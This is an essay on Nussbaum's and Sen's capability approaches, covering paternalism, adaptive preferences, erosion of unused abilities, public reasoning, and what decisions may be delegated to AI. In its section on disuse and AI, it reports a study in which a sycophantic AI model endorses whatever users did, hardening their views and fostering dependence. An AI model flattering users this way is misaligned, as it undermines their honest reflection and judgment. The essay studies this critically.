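Nussbaum's critics disagree about how far her theory avoids paternalism, meaning interference with people for their own good. Deneulin (2002), in *Perfectionism, Paternalism and Liberalism in Sen and Nussbaum's Capability Approach*, argued that it does not avoid paternalism when governments put it into practice, because they have to act on some view of which functionings are good. For example, a ministry that builds schools has decided that learning is worth more than the other ways children could spend those years.

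In *Capability Paternalism*, Rutger Claassen (2014) sorts the exceptions that Nussbaum allows into five categories in which a capability theory more or less has to promote functionings. He argues that some of these categories tend to expand. For example, someone who never exercises at forty may be unable to choose an active life at seventy, so a state that wants her to have that capability later has a reason to make her exercise now. The same argument applies to diet, sleep and savings. Claassen thinks three decisions determine how far the categories expand: how high the thresholds are, how long the list is, and whether people who have lost a capability through their own choices still have a claim to it. Nussbaum's thresholds are high and her list is long, so the first two decisions leave her theory open to this expansion.

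The widow's case is the hardest version of Claassen's problem. If practical reason needs regular use, his argument about exercise applies to the capability that is supposed to organize all the others. Concern for people's freedom would then give the state a reason to make them plan their lives.

In *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?* (2014), Ian Carter argues that capability theorists move back and forth between two views of how capabilities relate to functionings. On the first, an opportunity is valuable whatever comes of it, and the theory risks the fetishism that Sen found in Rawls. On the second, an opportunity is valuable because of the functioning it leads to, so the state may as well aim for the functioning. Carter argues that capability theorists could remove every trace of paternalism only by valuing freedom as such, apart from what it is a freedom to do.

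Nussbaum would not accept his solution, because she thinks some freedoms deserve no protection, such as the "freedom" to harass women at work, which men have defended in the name of liberty. Her list therefore keeps what Carter would call a trace of paternalism, because it protects some opportunities more than others based on their value. That seems acceptable, since a theory with no view about which freedoms matter could not explain what is wrong with the widow's situation. She is as free as ever to choose among many kinds of breakfast cereal.

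Some people reject a capability itself. Johnson (2014), in *Political Liberal or Comprehensive Capabilities?*, argues that leaving the functioning optional does not satisfy them, because securing practical reason for everyone can require functionings they think immoral. For example, a father who believes girls should not question scripture must pay taxes for a school that teaches them to question it, and live next door to women who do. Nussbaum replies that such critics can often find support for the capability somewhere in their own tradition. Johnson thinks this reply is itself dangerously paternalistic, because an outsider is explaining to believers what their religion really means.

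He concludes that Nussbaum must either shorten her list to what all reasonable people could accept or apply it only to people who accept all of it. He proposes that she instead give up political liberalism and defend the capabilities as true moral claims, while introducing them tactfully. This would make her theory more candid, and it would suit someone who believes that a girl's schooling matters whether or not her father agrees. But it would give up what Nussbaum most wanted to offer the obedient believer, a state that does not tell her she is living badly.

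### Contentment as evidence

The widow says she is happy with the arrangement, and she may well be. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster opened the modern discussion of adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983) with La Fontaine's version of the fable about a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that he would not have liked them. Elster distinguished the fox, whose preference changes without his noticing, from Stoics and Buddhists, who deliberately train themselves to want less and can say why.

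In her essay on Aristotle, Nussbaum adds that a confined life can keep people from feeling deprived. Women who have learned from childhood that education is not for them may sincerely not want it.

It would be intrusive, and usually impossible, for the state to examine people's preferences and discount the adapted ones. "I'm happy to leave it to him" can come from someone who has adjusted to having no choice or from someone who has deliberately shaped their own desires. Nussbaum avoids the problem by asking about capabilities. An official does not have to decide whether a woman who obeys her husband really wants to, only whether she can read, whether she has money of her own and whether anyone would hurt her if she stopped obeying.

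Other philosophers set a stricter standard. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* discusses Marina Oshana's case of a woman under the Taliban who accepts a subservient role because she believes that the Quran requires it. She may find that the role suits her values and gives her a sense of worth. Oshana still classes the woman as nonautonomous, because Oshana defines autonomy as authority over the choices that significantly affect the direction of one's life, and the woman has none.

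Nussbaum would reach a similar verdict about the woman in Afghanistan, but for a different reason, since she could not safely stop deferring to her husband. The two views differ if she moves to Canada, learns English, gets a job and continues to defer to him in everything. On Oshana's definition, she still lacks authority over her life while he makes the decisions. Nussbaum would say she now has the capability and is entitled to leave it unused. Nussbaum's answer is more respectful as long as the woman could really take the decisions back, which depends on how years of deference have affected her.

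### The claim that blocked abilities erode

Nussbaum argued in 1988 that conditions that keep adults from using an ability will, if they last long enough, erode the ability itself. Drawing on Aristotle, she added that an ability exists only "in a shadowy way" if circumstances never allow its use, since we would hesitate to call someone good who was always asleep. She therefore gave lawmakers the task of maintaining abilities in adults as well as training them in the young. In her 2011 book, she wrote more briefly that people usually acquire an internal capability through some kind of functioning and may lose it when they have no opportunity to function.

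Both versions are about people whom circumstances prevent from acting, and neither mentions people who could act but decline to. This difference is important for justice. Officials who prevent a man in an institution from deciding anything wrong him from the first day, even if his judgment stays sharp, whereas nobody wrongs the widow when she first leaves her decisions to her son, and perhaps nobody ever does.

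Whether a person is prevented from choosing or declines to choose matters less for what happens to her ability to choose. If abilities weaken from disuse, they should weaken whatever the reason for it. A leg in plaster loses muscle whether the patient broke it by accident or on purpose. Mill compares mental abilities to muscles, and the comparison suggests that Nussbaum's claim should extend from people who are prevented from choosing to people who decline to.

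But the two groups do not always get equally little practice. A dissident in prison, who controls almost nothing, may spend years thinking about how to live, and a believer who submits to her elders may examine her conscience every night. Practical reason includes reflection as well as decision, so someone can lose most of her decisions and keep reflecting. A busy manager, conversely, can make a hundred decisions a day and never ask what any of them is for. If Nussbaum and Mill are right, the ability to choose should weaken when people stop reflecting, which can happen whether or not they are allowed to choose.

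*The Effects of Choice and Enhanced Personal Responsibility for the Aged* (1976), an experiment by the American psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin, comes closer to the original claim than most research on skills. In a Connecticut nursing home, residents on one floor were told in a talk that they were responsible for arranging their rooms and their time, and each chose a plant to look after. Residents on another floor were told that the staff were responsible for them, and nurses watered their plants. By the psychologists' combined ratings, 93% of the first group improved over three weeks, while 71% of the second became more debilitated.

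The result is striking, but there were only 91 residents, and the two treatments went to two different floors, so any other difference between the floors could explain part of the gap. The ratings covered alertness, happiness and activity, not the ability to plan a life, though a person who is dull and withdrawn will probably plan badly. If the effect is real, it also suggests that some of the damage is reversible, because the first group improved when they got a few choices back.

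### Disuse and AI

People who use AI systems usually choose to and can stop, so they resemble the widow more than the man in the institution. Most of the research so far has measured skill at tasks. The clearest case comes from medicine, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), a study of four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it for only some patients.

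Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, or about six fewer patients per hundred. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they were still doing many without AI.

The comparison was observational, and other things changed too. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, against 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been tired or hurried. The study also lasted only a few months and cannot show whether the skill would have come back. Even if AI caused the whole decline, the doctors got worse at spotting growths, and a doctor who misses more adenomas can still be just as clear about whether she wants to remain a doctor.

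Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a randomized experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with an assistant much like ordinary ChatGPT, another with a version that gave hints written with teachers' help and held back the answers, and a third with only their books and notes. The first two groups scored 48% and 127% higher than the third on the practice problems. All the pupils then sat an exam without AI. Compared with the third group, pupils who had used the ordinary assistant scored 17% lower, and those who had used the hints did about as well.

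In Nussbaum's terms, these pupils failed to develop an internal capability rather than losing one, because the assistant did the work that would have developed it. The experiment supports her reason for treating children differently from adults. It also bears on adults who rely on noticing their own decline, because pupils who used the ordinary assistant did not think they had learned less.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) studied decisions about people's own lives, which are closer to forming a conception of the good than algebra is. Among about 2,300 participants in the United Kingdom, some spent twenty minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and others talked to it about lighter subjects. Three quarters of those who received advice later reported that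 they had followed it. Two to three weeks afterwards, their well-being was no higher than the comparison group's.

A person can follow advice and still exercise practical reason. Someone who asks a friend whether to change jobs, thinks it over and does what the friend suggested has planned her own life with help. The experiment measured whether people acted on the advice and how they felt, but not how much they thought it over.

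Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, came closer to studying reflection. They had people discuss a real quarrel of their own with an AI model. Some talked to a version that tended to endorse whatever the user had done, and others to one that did not. People who talked to the endorsing version came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated the model more highly and were more willing to use it again.

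Critical reflection includes being able to see that one has behaved badly, so this result concerns part of practical reason. But it is only a change of opinion after a single conversation, and a person who is too sure of herself then may still be able to reconsider later. The preference for the flattering model is more worrying, because people who choose their own adviser may keep choosing the one that spares them from reconsidering.

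The largest study of ordinary use comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used an automated classifier to sort about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. The second category is very close to Nussbaum's worry about practical reason, since it includes cases where a user asks Claude who is in the wrong in a relationship, or what to care about, and adopts the answer.

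Severe cases were rare. Potential for false beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgments in about 1 in 2,100, and for actions at odds with the user's values in about 1 in 6,000. Milder cases were much more common, at roughly 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Because so many people use these systems, even the rarest kind would affect many people. Another AI model judged the conversations, using definitions from a company with an interest in the result. The numbers also describe single conversations, so a user who slowly hands over her decisions in a hundred sensible exchanges would probably not be counted as a severe case.

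Users tended to rate conversations with disempowerment potential more highly than others. But ratings were lower than usual where there were signs that the user had acted on distorted judgments or sent a message that Claude had written for them. Some of these users said they wished they had followed their own intuition. They had handed over a decision, but they could still judge the result by their own values. The widow had lost that ability and would have rated her son's management highly every year.

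## Why Sen refuses a fixed list, and Nussbaum's answer

Nussbaum can say that the widow has lost something a just society owed her, because practical reason is on Nussbaum's list. Sen also wants people to be able to plan their lives, but he thinks they have to decide together which capabilities matter, rather than have a philosopher settle it for every society.

### What Sen objects to

People draw up lists of capabilities for different purposes. Someone measuring extreme poverty can learn a lot from a few items, such as being well nourished and escaping preventable disease. Nearly everyone in Sweden has these, so someone comparing men and women there would have to ask instead who gives up work to look after the children. Sen helped the Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq design the Human Development Index of 1990, which covers only length of life, education and income. According to the Internet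 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach*, Sen thought the index crude, but Haq persuaded him that only a single figure could compete with national income for attention.

Which capabilities matter most also changes with conditions. Sen (2004) gives the example of India in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*. When the country became independent in 1947, it was reasonable to concentrate on elementary schooling and basic health, and not to worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. The internet has since made that ability important to all Indians. Understanding can also change while conditions stay the same. Women had long lacked freedom from fixed family roles before feminist economists brought out its importance.

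These would only be reasons to keep a list up to date. Sen's more fundamental reason is that selecting and weighing capabilities is work for public reasoning, open discussion in which people give reasons, learn new things and sometimes change their minds. Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, argues that a fixed list drawn entirely from theory leaves citizens no useful part in deciding what it should include and why. He accepts lists as such, and has often given examples of his own, but he objects to a list that is complete, so that nobody can add to it, and fixed, so that no discussion can change it, which he called a "mausoleum" in 2004.

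Even people who agree on a list have to decide how much each item counts. Sen thinks they can often reach a decision without agreeing on exact weights. Suppose, to adapt an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that four councillors value a unit of literacy at 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 of a unit of health. One plan offers one unit of literacy and two of health, and a second offers two of literacy and one of health. Measured in units of health, the first plan is worth between 2.2 and 2.5 to the councillors and the second between 1.4 and 2, so all four prefer the first. They would disagree, however, about giving up one unit of health for three of literacy. The councillor who values literacy most would accept, and the two who value it least would refuse.

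Much of Sen's objection does not apply to Nussbaum's list, which is meant only to say what every just society owes its members, and which she calls open-ended and has revised. The development ethicist Crocker (2008), in *Evaluating Functionings and Capabilities*, reports that she credits discussions in India, especially with women's groups, for her greater emphasis on bodily integrity, property and employment. Other people's arguments have therefore partly shaped what she includes in control over one's environment. The philosopher of education DeCesare (2011), in *Two Versions of the Capability Approach*, still objects that Nussbaum does not explain whom she consulted or how, and that she relies more on intuition than on considered judgment.

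### Agency and well-being

In his Dewey Lectures, which he gave at Columbia University in 1984, Sen separated two kinds of freedom. Well-being freedom is the freedom to achieve one's own well-being. Agency freedom is the freedom to bring about whatever one values, whether or not it does one any good. Since people can have either freedom without using it, Sen also distinguishes what they are free to achieve from what they do achieve. Gandhi's fasts against British rule, which Sen often mentions, illustrate all four combinations:

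| | What Gandhi was free to achieve | What he achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Being well fed | Hunger and weakness |
| Agency | Resisting British rule, by fasting or in other ways | Whatever the fasts did to weaken British rule |

More freedom can leave a person worse off. In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen describes a doctor who wants to work in a very poor country but cannot afford to go. A rise in income gives her more well-being freedom and more agency freedom. If she then goes, her well-being may fall as a result of her greater freedom.

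Sen also separates getting what one would choose from making the choice oneself. In one example, a man is unconscious after a traffic accident, and the doctor can treat him in either of two ways. One treatment would be slightly better for his health, but his companion knows he would refuse it because it involved harming animals, so she asks for the other. Sen thinks she has served the man's freedom because he gets what he would have chosen, even though he controlled nothing. He calls this effective power, as opposed to control. Sen adds that modern societies are too complicated for each person to control everything that affects her life, so her freedom depends partly on how other people use the control they have.

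Nussbaum does not use the distinction between agency and well-being. She explains in *Women and Human Development* that the ideas behind it are important, but that the distinction between capability and functioning can express everything that matters in them. She also worries that the utilitarian associations of "well-being" will make readers think of a passive state of satisfaction, when both she and Sen care about activity.

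She is right about most cases. The doctor who goes to work abroad uses two capabilities on Nussbaum's list, practical reason in planning the move and affiliation in caring for strangers. Nussbaum's theory even has a counterpart to the case of the unconscious man, in which a guardian acts for a person who cannot act for herself. But people also value things that they have no part in. If a vaccine ends an epidemic in the poor country while the doctor is still saving for her ticket, something she wanted has happened without any functioning on her part. Nussbaum's theory has no place for this kind of success, and it may not need one, because no government owes people the success of their causes. Sen wants to describe everything a person may care about when she judges a policy, which includes more than her own advantage.

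### When it matters who chose

Sen imagines a woman called Natasha who decides to go out for the evening. If self-appointed guardians of morals force her to stay at home and polish other people's shoes, she cannot do what she wanted, and somebody else has decided for her. If they order her to go out instead, she does what she would have done anyway, but they have still violated her freedom. Sen distinguishes the opportunity aspect of freedom, which is what a person is able to achieve, from the process aspect, which concerns how things come about, including whether she makes the choice herself and whether the procedure is fair.

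In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen argued that the act of choosing can be part of what makes an outcome good or bad. His "culmination outcome" is the final result alone, while his "comprehensive outcome" also includes how it came about. Natasha's two evenings out have the same culmination outcome, but the one she chose is better. Choosing can also make things worse. A guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led him to the most comfortable chair, but he may not want to rush to take it himself and may sincerely prefer that somebody else decide.

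Sen does not think capabilities can cover the process aspect of freedom. With equal care, women tend to live longer than men. If justice required only that everyone have an equal capability to live long, hospitals would have a reason to give men more attention than women with the same illness. Sen thinks this would be plainly unfair to the women, and that fair process can outweigh equal capability.

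Nussbaum can reach the same verdicts within her list. When the guardians order Natasha out, she has the functioning of going out but not the capability, since she could not have stayed in. A hospital that neglected women would violate the protection against discrimination that Nussbaum includes under affiliation. Her theory is simpler as a result, though it counts as capabilities some things that are really claims about how others must treat us.

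Crocker (2006), in *Sen and Deliberative Democracy*, notes that Sen has increasingly described agency as the process aspect of freedom. Agency and the process aspect overlap but are not the same, because the companion at the hospital respects the man's agency even though the man takes no part in the process.

If it matters how a result comes about, it also matters how a society arrives at its list. DeCesare suspects that Sen would reject even a complete and accurate list if people had not worked it out for themselves, and argues that working out a list has more value than adopting an identical one. But the people who gain from this process are those who take part. A girl whose village discusses its priorities without her, and leaves out her schooling, gets neither the schooling nor the benefit of having been heard.

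### Freedoms that conflict and freedoms that are bad

In *Development as Freedom* (1999) Sen wrote of "the perspective of freedom" and treated capabilities as instances of freedom in general. Nussbaum doubts that promoting freedom in general is a coherent goal. One person is free to do something only if others may not stop her, so every freedom limits somebody. A factory's freedom to pollute a river, for example, limits other people's freedom to enjoy clean water. A government that sets out to increase freedom still has to decide which people should be free to do which things.

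Some freedoms are also bad. Most societies have held that a husband has a right to have intercourse with his wife whether or not she consents, and Nussbaum notes that men greatly resented the laws that took this freedom away. She concludes that theorists of justice should say openly which freedoms do not deserve protection.

At a conference in Bielefeld in July 2001, Sen replied that freedom in itself is always good, though people can use it badly. He compared it to male strength, which he considered good in itself although men can use it to beat women. Nussbaum answered that it depends on how the freedom is defined. Some freedoms include injustice in their definition, such as the freedom to rape one's wife without penalty, or to hang out a sign saying "No Blacks here". She finds it absurd to call these good in themselves and bad only in use.

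Nussbaum has the stronger argument here. A strong man can carry a child out of a burning house, so his strength has value apart from its use in assault, but the freedom to rape one's wife with impunity has only one use. Sen could describe the freedom more broadly, as the freedom to live one's married life without interference from the police, which does have good uses. But a law against marital rape removes a single option and leaves most of that broader freedom in place. If every freedom is good in itself, the husband loses something of value, though his wife's safety far outweighs it. For Nussbaum, he loses nothing that a legislature should weigh. Both would pass the law, but she explains better why the husband's loss of that option shouldn't count against it.

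Sen's work contains a stronger reply. He measures a person's capability by the lives she has reason to value, not by the number of her options. Eradicating malaria removes the option of living among infected mosquitoes, but he still counts it as an increase in capability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends him against Nussbaum in a similar way, arguing that judging what people have reason to value already involves an ethical judgment about the options. This answers the charge that he favours every freedom alike. But Sen then relies on "reason to value" to pick out which freedoms matter, as Nussbaum relies on her list, and somebody has to say what the phrase includes.

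Nussbaum also argues that a theory of justice needs content. If a constitution promised citizens only "freedom understood as capability", a judge could not tell whether the country was keeping its promise. Sen mainly answers complaints like this by saying that the capability approach is not a theory of justice, only a way of assessing how much effective freedom people have. This defends the approach, but the complaint still applies to Sen because he makes many judgments about justice.

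Nussbaum would let each nation decide the details of the list and how to put it into practice, but she rejects leaving the content itself to each nation's public discussion. If girls had a claim to education only where their nation believed they did, justice would depend on people's existing preferences, a dependence Sen has opposed throughout his career. Gandhi's and Martin Luther King's demands were justified long before most people accepted them.

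Sen can agree with this. He thinks that public reasoning extends across borders and that the majority can be wrong, so a foreigner who argues that a nation should educate its girls is taking part in the discussion. He and Nussbaum both allow people to make radical claims that their fellow citizens reject. They differ over what should happen when the arguments fail to persuade.

### Whether Sen has a list after all

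In 1995 Crocker compared the capabilities Sen had mentioned as examples with the items and sub-items on Nussbaum's list. He counted 12 that they shared, 13 that only Nussbaum had and one that only Sen had. David Clark later added Sen's *Inequality Reexamined* to the comparison and found eight more that only Sen had, so the count depends on which of Sen's books are included.

Nussbaum thinks Sen would never let a government excuse its neglect of health or schooling by appealing to religious or cultural pluralism. She concludes that she and Sen are "both, in effect, making a list", and that they can disagree only about its length and contents. Crocker now thinks his own count is misleading, because Sen gives examples of what people have reason to value, whereas Nussbaum prescribes her items to every government.

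Sen condemns famine, untreated disease and censorship wherever they occur, so he cannot consistently regard food, medicine and free speech as things a country might reasonably leave out. But he can hold that a few capabilities are urgent everywhere without accepting that Nussbaum's list is complete or that no amount of one item makes up for a lack of another. In 1993 he said he had no great objection to a single list of functionings for a good life, but worried that hers might be badly overspecified.

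Suppose a country holds a long debate in which the poor take a full part, and decides that its constitution should protect health, schooling and political rights but not play. Nussbaum would say the citizens have made a mistake about justice. Sen could say they have weighed the matter properly, and that a philosopher who disagrees should try to persuade them. If they left out schooling for girls, he could challenge the decision by asking whether the girls were heard and whether the reasons would stand up to questions from people outside the country.

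### Between a list and no list

Several philosophers have looked for a position between these two. Ingrid Robeyns, a Belgian philosopher and economist, thinks researchers need lists but that no single list suits every study, so she proposes rules for making them. Researchers should state their list openly, explain how they arrived at it and choose a level of abstraction that suits its use. For practical work, they should start with an ideal list and then cut it down to what data and money allow. The list should also cover everything important without including items that reduce to others. Robeyns's own list for studying gender inequality in rich countries has 14 items. One is being able to decide how to spend one's time, which Nussbaum does not list separately.

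According to the teaching notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160*, Robeyns and Nussbaum both put proposals to educated audiences, listen to criticism and revise, and it is doubtful that Robeyns would let a vote settle the list either. Melanie Walker, who studied girls' schooling in South Africa, went further in consulting the people concerned by working out a provisional list in discussion with the girls. DeCesare points out that her list overlapped with Nussbaum's on bodily health, bodily integrity, emotions and, to some degree, social relations.

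Sabina Alkire, who works on evaluating aid projects, proposes that philosophers identify the basic dimensions of a good life and that local groups decide what each dimension means for them and how much it matters. The philosophers ask why people do what they do, then why they want that, until no further reason is available. Alkire arrives this way at life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion. When she assessed projects in Pakistan, she found that very poor people valued religion and social participation as well as material things. Her dimensions include practical reason but not political control, perhaps because people seldom give having a vote as the final reason for what they do.

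Political control is nearly central to the work of the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) argues that justice should protect people from oppressive relationships and enable them to function as equal citizens in a democracy. On this view, people are entitled to whatever capabilities this requires, including health, education and fair conditions of work, but not to others, such as being good at cards. This gives Anderson a more definite test for what belongs on the list than "dignity" gives Nussbaum. But Anderson's test, like one based on agency, would probably remove laughter and the relation to other species from Nussbaum's list.

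Rutger Claassen calls the selection of capabilities the approach's "Achilles heel". In *Making Capability Lists* (2011), he defended philosophers against the charge that they push citizens aside by drawing up lists, arguing that a philosopher can offer her list as a contribution to democratic debate without claiming the power to enact it. Crocker agrees that philosophical and public discussion can help each other, but stresses that philosophers aim only at truth or reasoned agreement, whereas citizens also have to choose policies and commit to them. So a philosopher could be right about the list and still have no authority to impose it. Nussbaum accepts this, writing that her theory would be "a prescription for tyranny" if it bypassed the nation.

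Crocker wants Nussbaum to go further. He would give the list to a constitutional assembly as a set of options to discuss, and let citizens rank capabilities when they cannot have them all, as when security conflicts with civil liberties. He sees these as ordinary political choices, whereas Nussbaum sees them as tragic. He argues that respecting people's agency means letting them form values together as well as individually. He shares Nussbaum's fear that majorities will oppress minorities, but thinks a decision that everyone has discussed will probably reflect some of the minority's concerns. This seems optimistic, because members of a despised group may speak at every meeting without persuading anyone.

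### What public reasoning requires

Suppose a village holds a meeting to choose the capabilities that matter most to it. Women may not attend, and a third of the men work for a landlord who is in the room. Sen would not call this public reasoning, because half the village is excluded and many of the men are afraid to speak. The meeting could not fix this by voting on whether to admit women, since that vote would have the same defects. A society that relies on public reasoning must therefore protect people's ability to take part before the discussion begins, whatever the participants would have decided.

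Taking part requires much of what Nussbaum calls practical reason and political control. People must be able to examine their own views, and to speak, vote and organize without being punished. DeCesare finds the same assumption in Walker's study, since the girls needed some skill in discussion before they could help make the list. Sen would accept a good deal of this. He has said that political rights are important for working out what people need, as well as for meeting those needs.

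Jansson (2016), in *Sen’s Perfectionist ‘Reason To Value’*, thinks Sen's reliance on discussion undermines his claim to leave the choice of values open. Sen treats discussion as valuable, although no discussion established that it is. The capabilities people need for discussion must then also be valuable in advance, so a theorist can identify at least some of the capabilities that everyone has reason to value. Jansson adds that Sen's method favours independent and critical people over those who take their values from tradition, a religious leader or a grandmother.

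Sen wants people to test their own values against other people's experience, as well as attend meetings, because a single viewpoint can mislead us, just as the sun and the moon look the same size from the earth. A villager who defers to her grandmother in everything has not done this, so the charge that Sen is not neutral has some merit. The charge is much weaker against public discussion as a way of making common decisions. A monk who has promised to obey his abbot can still think that a government should give reasons for its taxes and let people reply.

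Sen might say that these protections are requirements of fair process, not a list of capabilities. He does treat political liberty and fair procedure as separate from capabilities. But the woman whose husband threatens to beat her if she votes has every procedural right, and the village would still decide without her. If Sen wants her to take part, he also has to secure her capability to do so.

The argument also gives Sen a reason to protect perhaps half of Nussbaum's list, since people cannot reason in public if they are starving, ill or illiterate. But food and medicine only make it possible to take part, whereas taking part itself consists in forming a judgment and having a say. It probably also includes being able to listen to others and count as their equal, which would bring in much of affiliation. Political control is therefore foundational for Sen in a way it is not for Nussbaum.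 She makes practical reason and affiliation architectonic because they shape how a person eats, works and worships. For Sen, people also need political control to settle which of those activities a society should protect.

The argument justifies protecting less than Nussbaum's two capabilities cover. A woman whose father will choose her husband could still speak well at a meeting about water and roads, so public reasoning on those subjects would not suffer. But Sen also wants people to discuss which lives they have reason to value, and she cannot contribute much to that if her own life is not open to question. He therefore has to protect her ability to think about marriage as well.

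The argument also leaves open who should stop a majority from taking these protections away. Crocker quotes the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that a constitution can protect democracy's "internal morality", which a system violates if many people cannot vote. On this view, a court that struck down a law against women's attendance would be defending public reasoning, not overruling it. The material half of control is harder to specify in advance. The labourers in the village need enough independence from the landlord to contradict him, and an acre of their own, a secure tenancy or a secret ballot might each give them some. Sen could let them debate which they need, as long as the landlord does not decide who speaks.

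## Which decisions AI may take over on each view

Neither Nussbaum nor Sen seems to have said which decisions people may hand over to machines. Nussbaum has lately been writing about law and opera, as Coloma (2026) notes in *Library of Congress awards John W. Kluge Prize to Martha C. Nussbaum*. Sen mentioned AI in a 2025 talk in London. According to The Wire's column on the talk, *Reimagining Liberalism*, he thinks universities have a special role in sustaining science and reason while AI and other tools overload people with information. This fits his belief in public reasoning but gives no guidance on what to delegate. Any test based on either view therefore has to be drawn from what they wrote about guardians, husbands, officials and voters, and they might reject it.

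### Nussbaum's test

Nussbaum's theory is about what governments owe people. A government could use her test to decide which decisions it may automate itself, and when it has to step in because an employer or a company has automated one. The test doesn't cover a person's everyday choices about using AI, such as whether to ask a chatbot what to cook.

Nussbaum told Yascha Mounk, in *Martha Nussbaum on Living (and Eating) Morally*, that political principles should avoid concepts some citizens would completely reject, such as the "immortal soul". A government that followed her would have to justify a ban on AI judges or AI planners by showing what people lose, not by claiming that machines have no souls or that a life planned by a machine is shallow.

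Four questions, in this order, cover what she says people must not lose:

1. Which of the ten central capabilities does the decision affect?
2. Does every person stay at or above the threshold for each of them?
3. Did the person choose the handover, can she reverse it, and does she keep the ability to decide for herself?
4. Does everyone keep an equal share of political control?

*A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) is the most detailed work on how AI tools affect the capabilities. Ratti and Graves judge a tool by its effect on Nussbaum's ten capabilities and, like her, accept no trade-offs between them. They pay most attention to "conversion factors", the personal, social and environmental conditions that let someone turn a resource into a real opportunity. For example, a bicycle greatly extends what people can do in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but not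 in a desert. The designers of an AI tool assume, often without noticing, that its users already have some of these conditions in place.

One such assumption did serious damage in American health care. A widely used algorithm estimated how ill patients were from how much had been spent on their care. Because Black patients had less access to care, less had been spent on them, and the algorithm rated them healthier than equally sick white patients. Ratti and Graves conclude that the tool extended the capability for health only to people who already had access to a doctor.

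To catch such mistakes, they propose an internal audit. Developers write down how they built the tool, and a program flags the passages that involve conversion factors. Ethicists or social scientists then review those passages and discuss changes with the developers. This would help with the first two questions, though a company may not audit itself thoroughly.

The audit is less informative about who should make the decision. Ratti and Graves imagine a company that uses AI to pick diabetic patients who will receive free meals. They warn that delivering meals without considering the patients' agency would be ineffective, because adults choose what they eat. Nussbaum would object even if the deliveries were effective, because she objects to feeding people well without giving them any power to plan their own nutrition.

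It is more sensible to read the second question as ruling out handovers that push anyone below a threshold, or further below one, than as ruling out any tool that leaves someone below a threshold. In a country where many people are already below the threshold for health, the stricter reading would forbid almost any new tool, including one that brought diagnosis to villages without a doctor. If a tool lifts some people above the threshold for health and pushes others below the threshold for practical reason, the government faces a tragic choice and owes something to those who lose. Higher profits and shorter queues are not entitlements, so they do not create a tragic choice and cannot make up for pushing anyone below a threshold.

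The third question applies to decisions that belong to one person, such as where to work. Nobody chooses individually to have officials decide who gets a pension, with or without software. For public decisions like these, people need to be able to understand them, challenge them and help elect those responsible for them.

Keeping the ability to decide is the hardest part to check, because an arrangement that leaves someone's judgment intact this year may not do so in ten years. The research on disuse has measured skills such as spotting growths in the bowel, but nobody has yet followed people's ability to plan their lives over a decade.

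In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that it is not enough for AI systems to do what people intend, as many researchers want. A system can change what people intend, and a person whose goals have shrunk to fit the system will report that it serves her perfectly. They formally define agency-preserving interactions in terms of how much agency people will have later, and show in simple simulations how a system that learns to recommend actions can reduce that agency.

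The resemblance to adaptive preferences is close, and so far their argument supports Nussbaum's third question. But they also think that AI systems, rather than people, must increasingly judge whether an interaction preserves agency. This remedy is risky, because someone who had already handed over the details of her life to AI would also be relying on it to judge whether she had kept her agency. A system could usefully warn her that she had not questioned its advice for a year, as long as she did the questioning herself.

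### Sen's test

Sen would first ask who authorized handing the decision to AI and whether the people it affects could take part in the discussion, rather than start from Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities. He would then consider the purpose of the handover and its effect on people's agency freedom as well as their well-being freedom.

Whether a piece of software is acceptable can depend on what it is used for. A program that compares tax records with benefit records can find people who are entitled to help and have not claimed it, or people whose payments the government can stop. Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, calls it "ethics and AI" when someone judges a system's tasks and goals by existing commitments, and "ethics in AI" when someone tries to build those commitments into its design. His example of the first is a 2019 United Nations plan, which holds that AI should serve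 development goals and human rights that countries have already agreed on. Most questions about delegating decisions to AI are also of the first kind. Better training data can make a benefits program more accurate, but it cannot settle whether the government should use the program to stop people's payments.

Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, applies Sen's criticism of Rawls to the design of AI systems. He separates the measure of justice, which is the thing to be distributed, from the rule for distributing it. When researchers demand equal predictive accuracy for different groups, accuracy is the measure and equality is the rule. He thinks researchers argue a great deal about rules but tend to treat the measure as some resource, and so inherit the bias against disabled people that capability theorists found in Rawls. Suppose a program that awards places on a training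 course is equally accurate for applicants who use wheelchairs and for everyone else. If the classroom is up two flights of stairs, the wheelchair users cannot use their places. Lundgard suggests measuring capabilities instead, through a participatory and democratic process, which is close to what Sen would want.

Public reasoning is needed for decisions that bind people who have not agreed to them, and for general rules, such as whether a company may take a commission on the investments its AI assistant recommends. Within those rules, people can make their own choices, such as whether to use a budgeting app.

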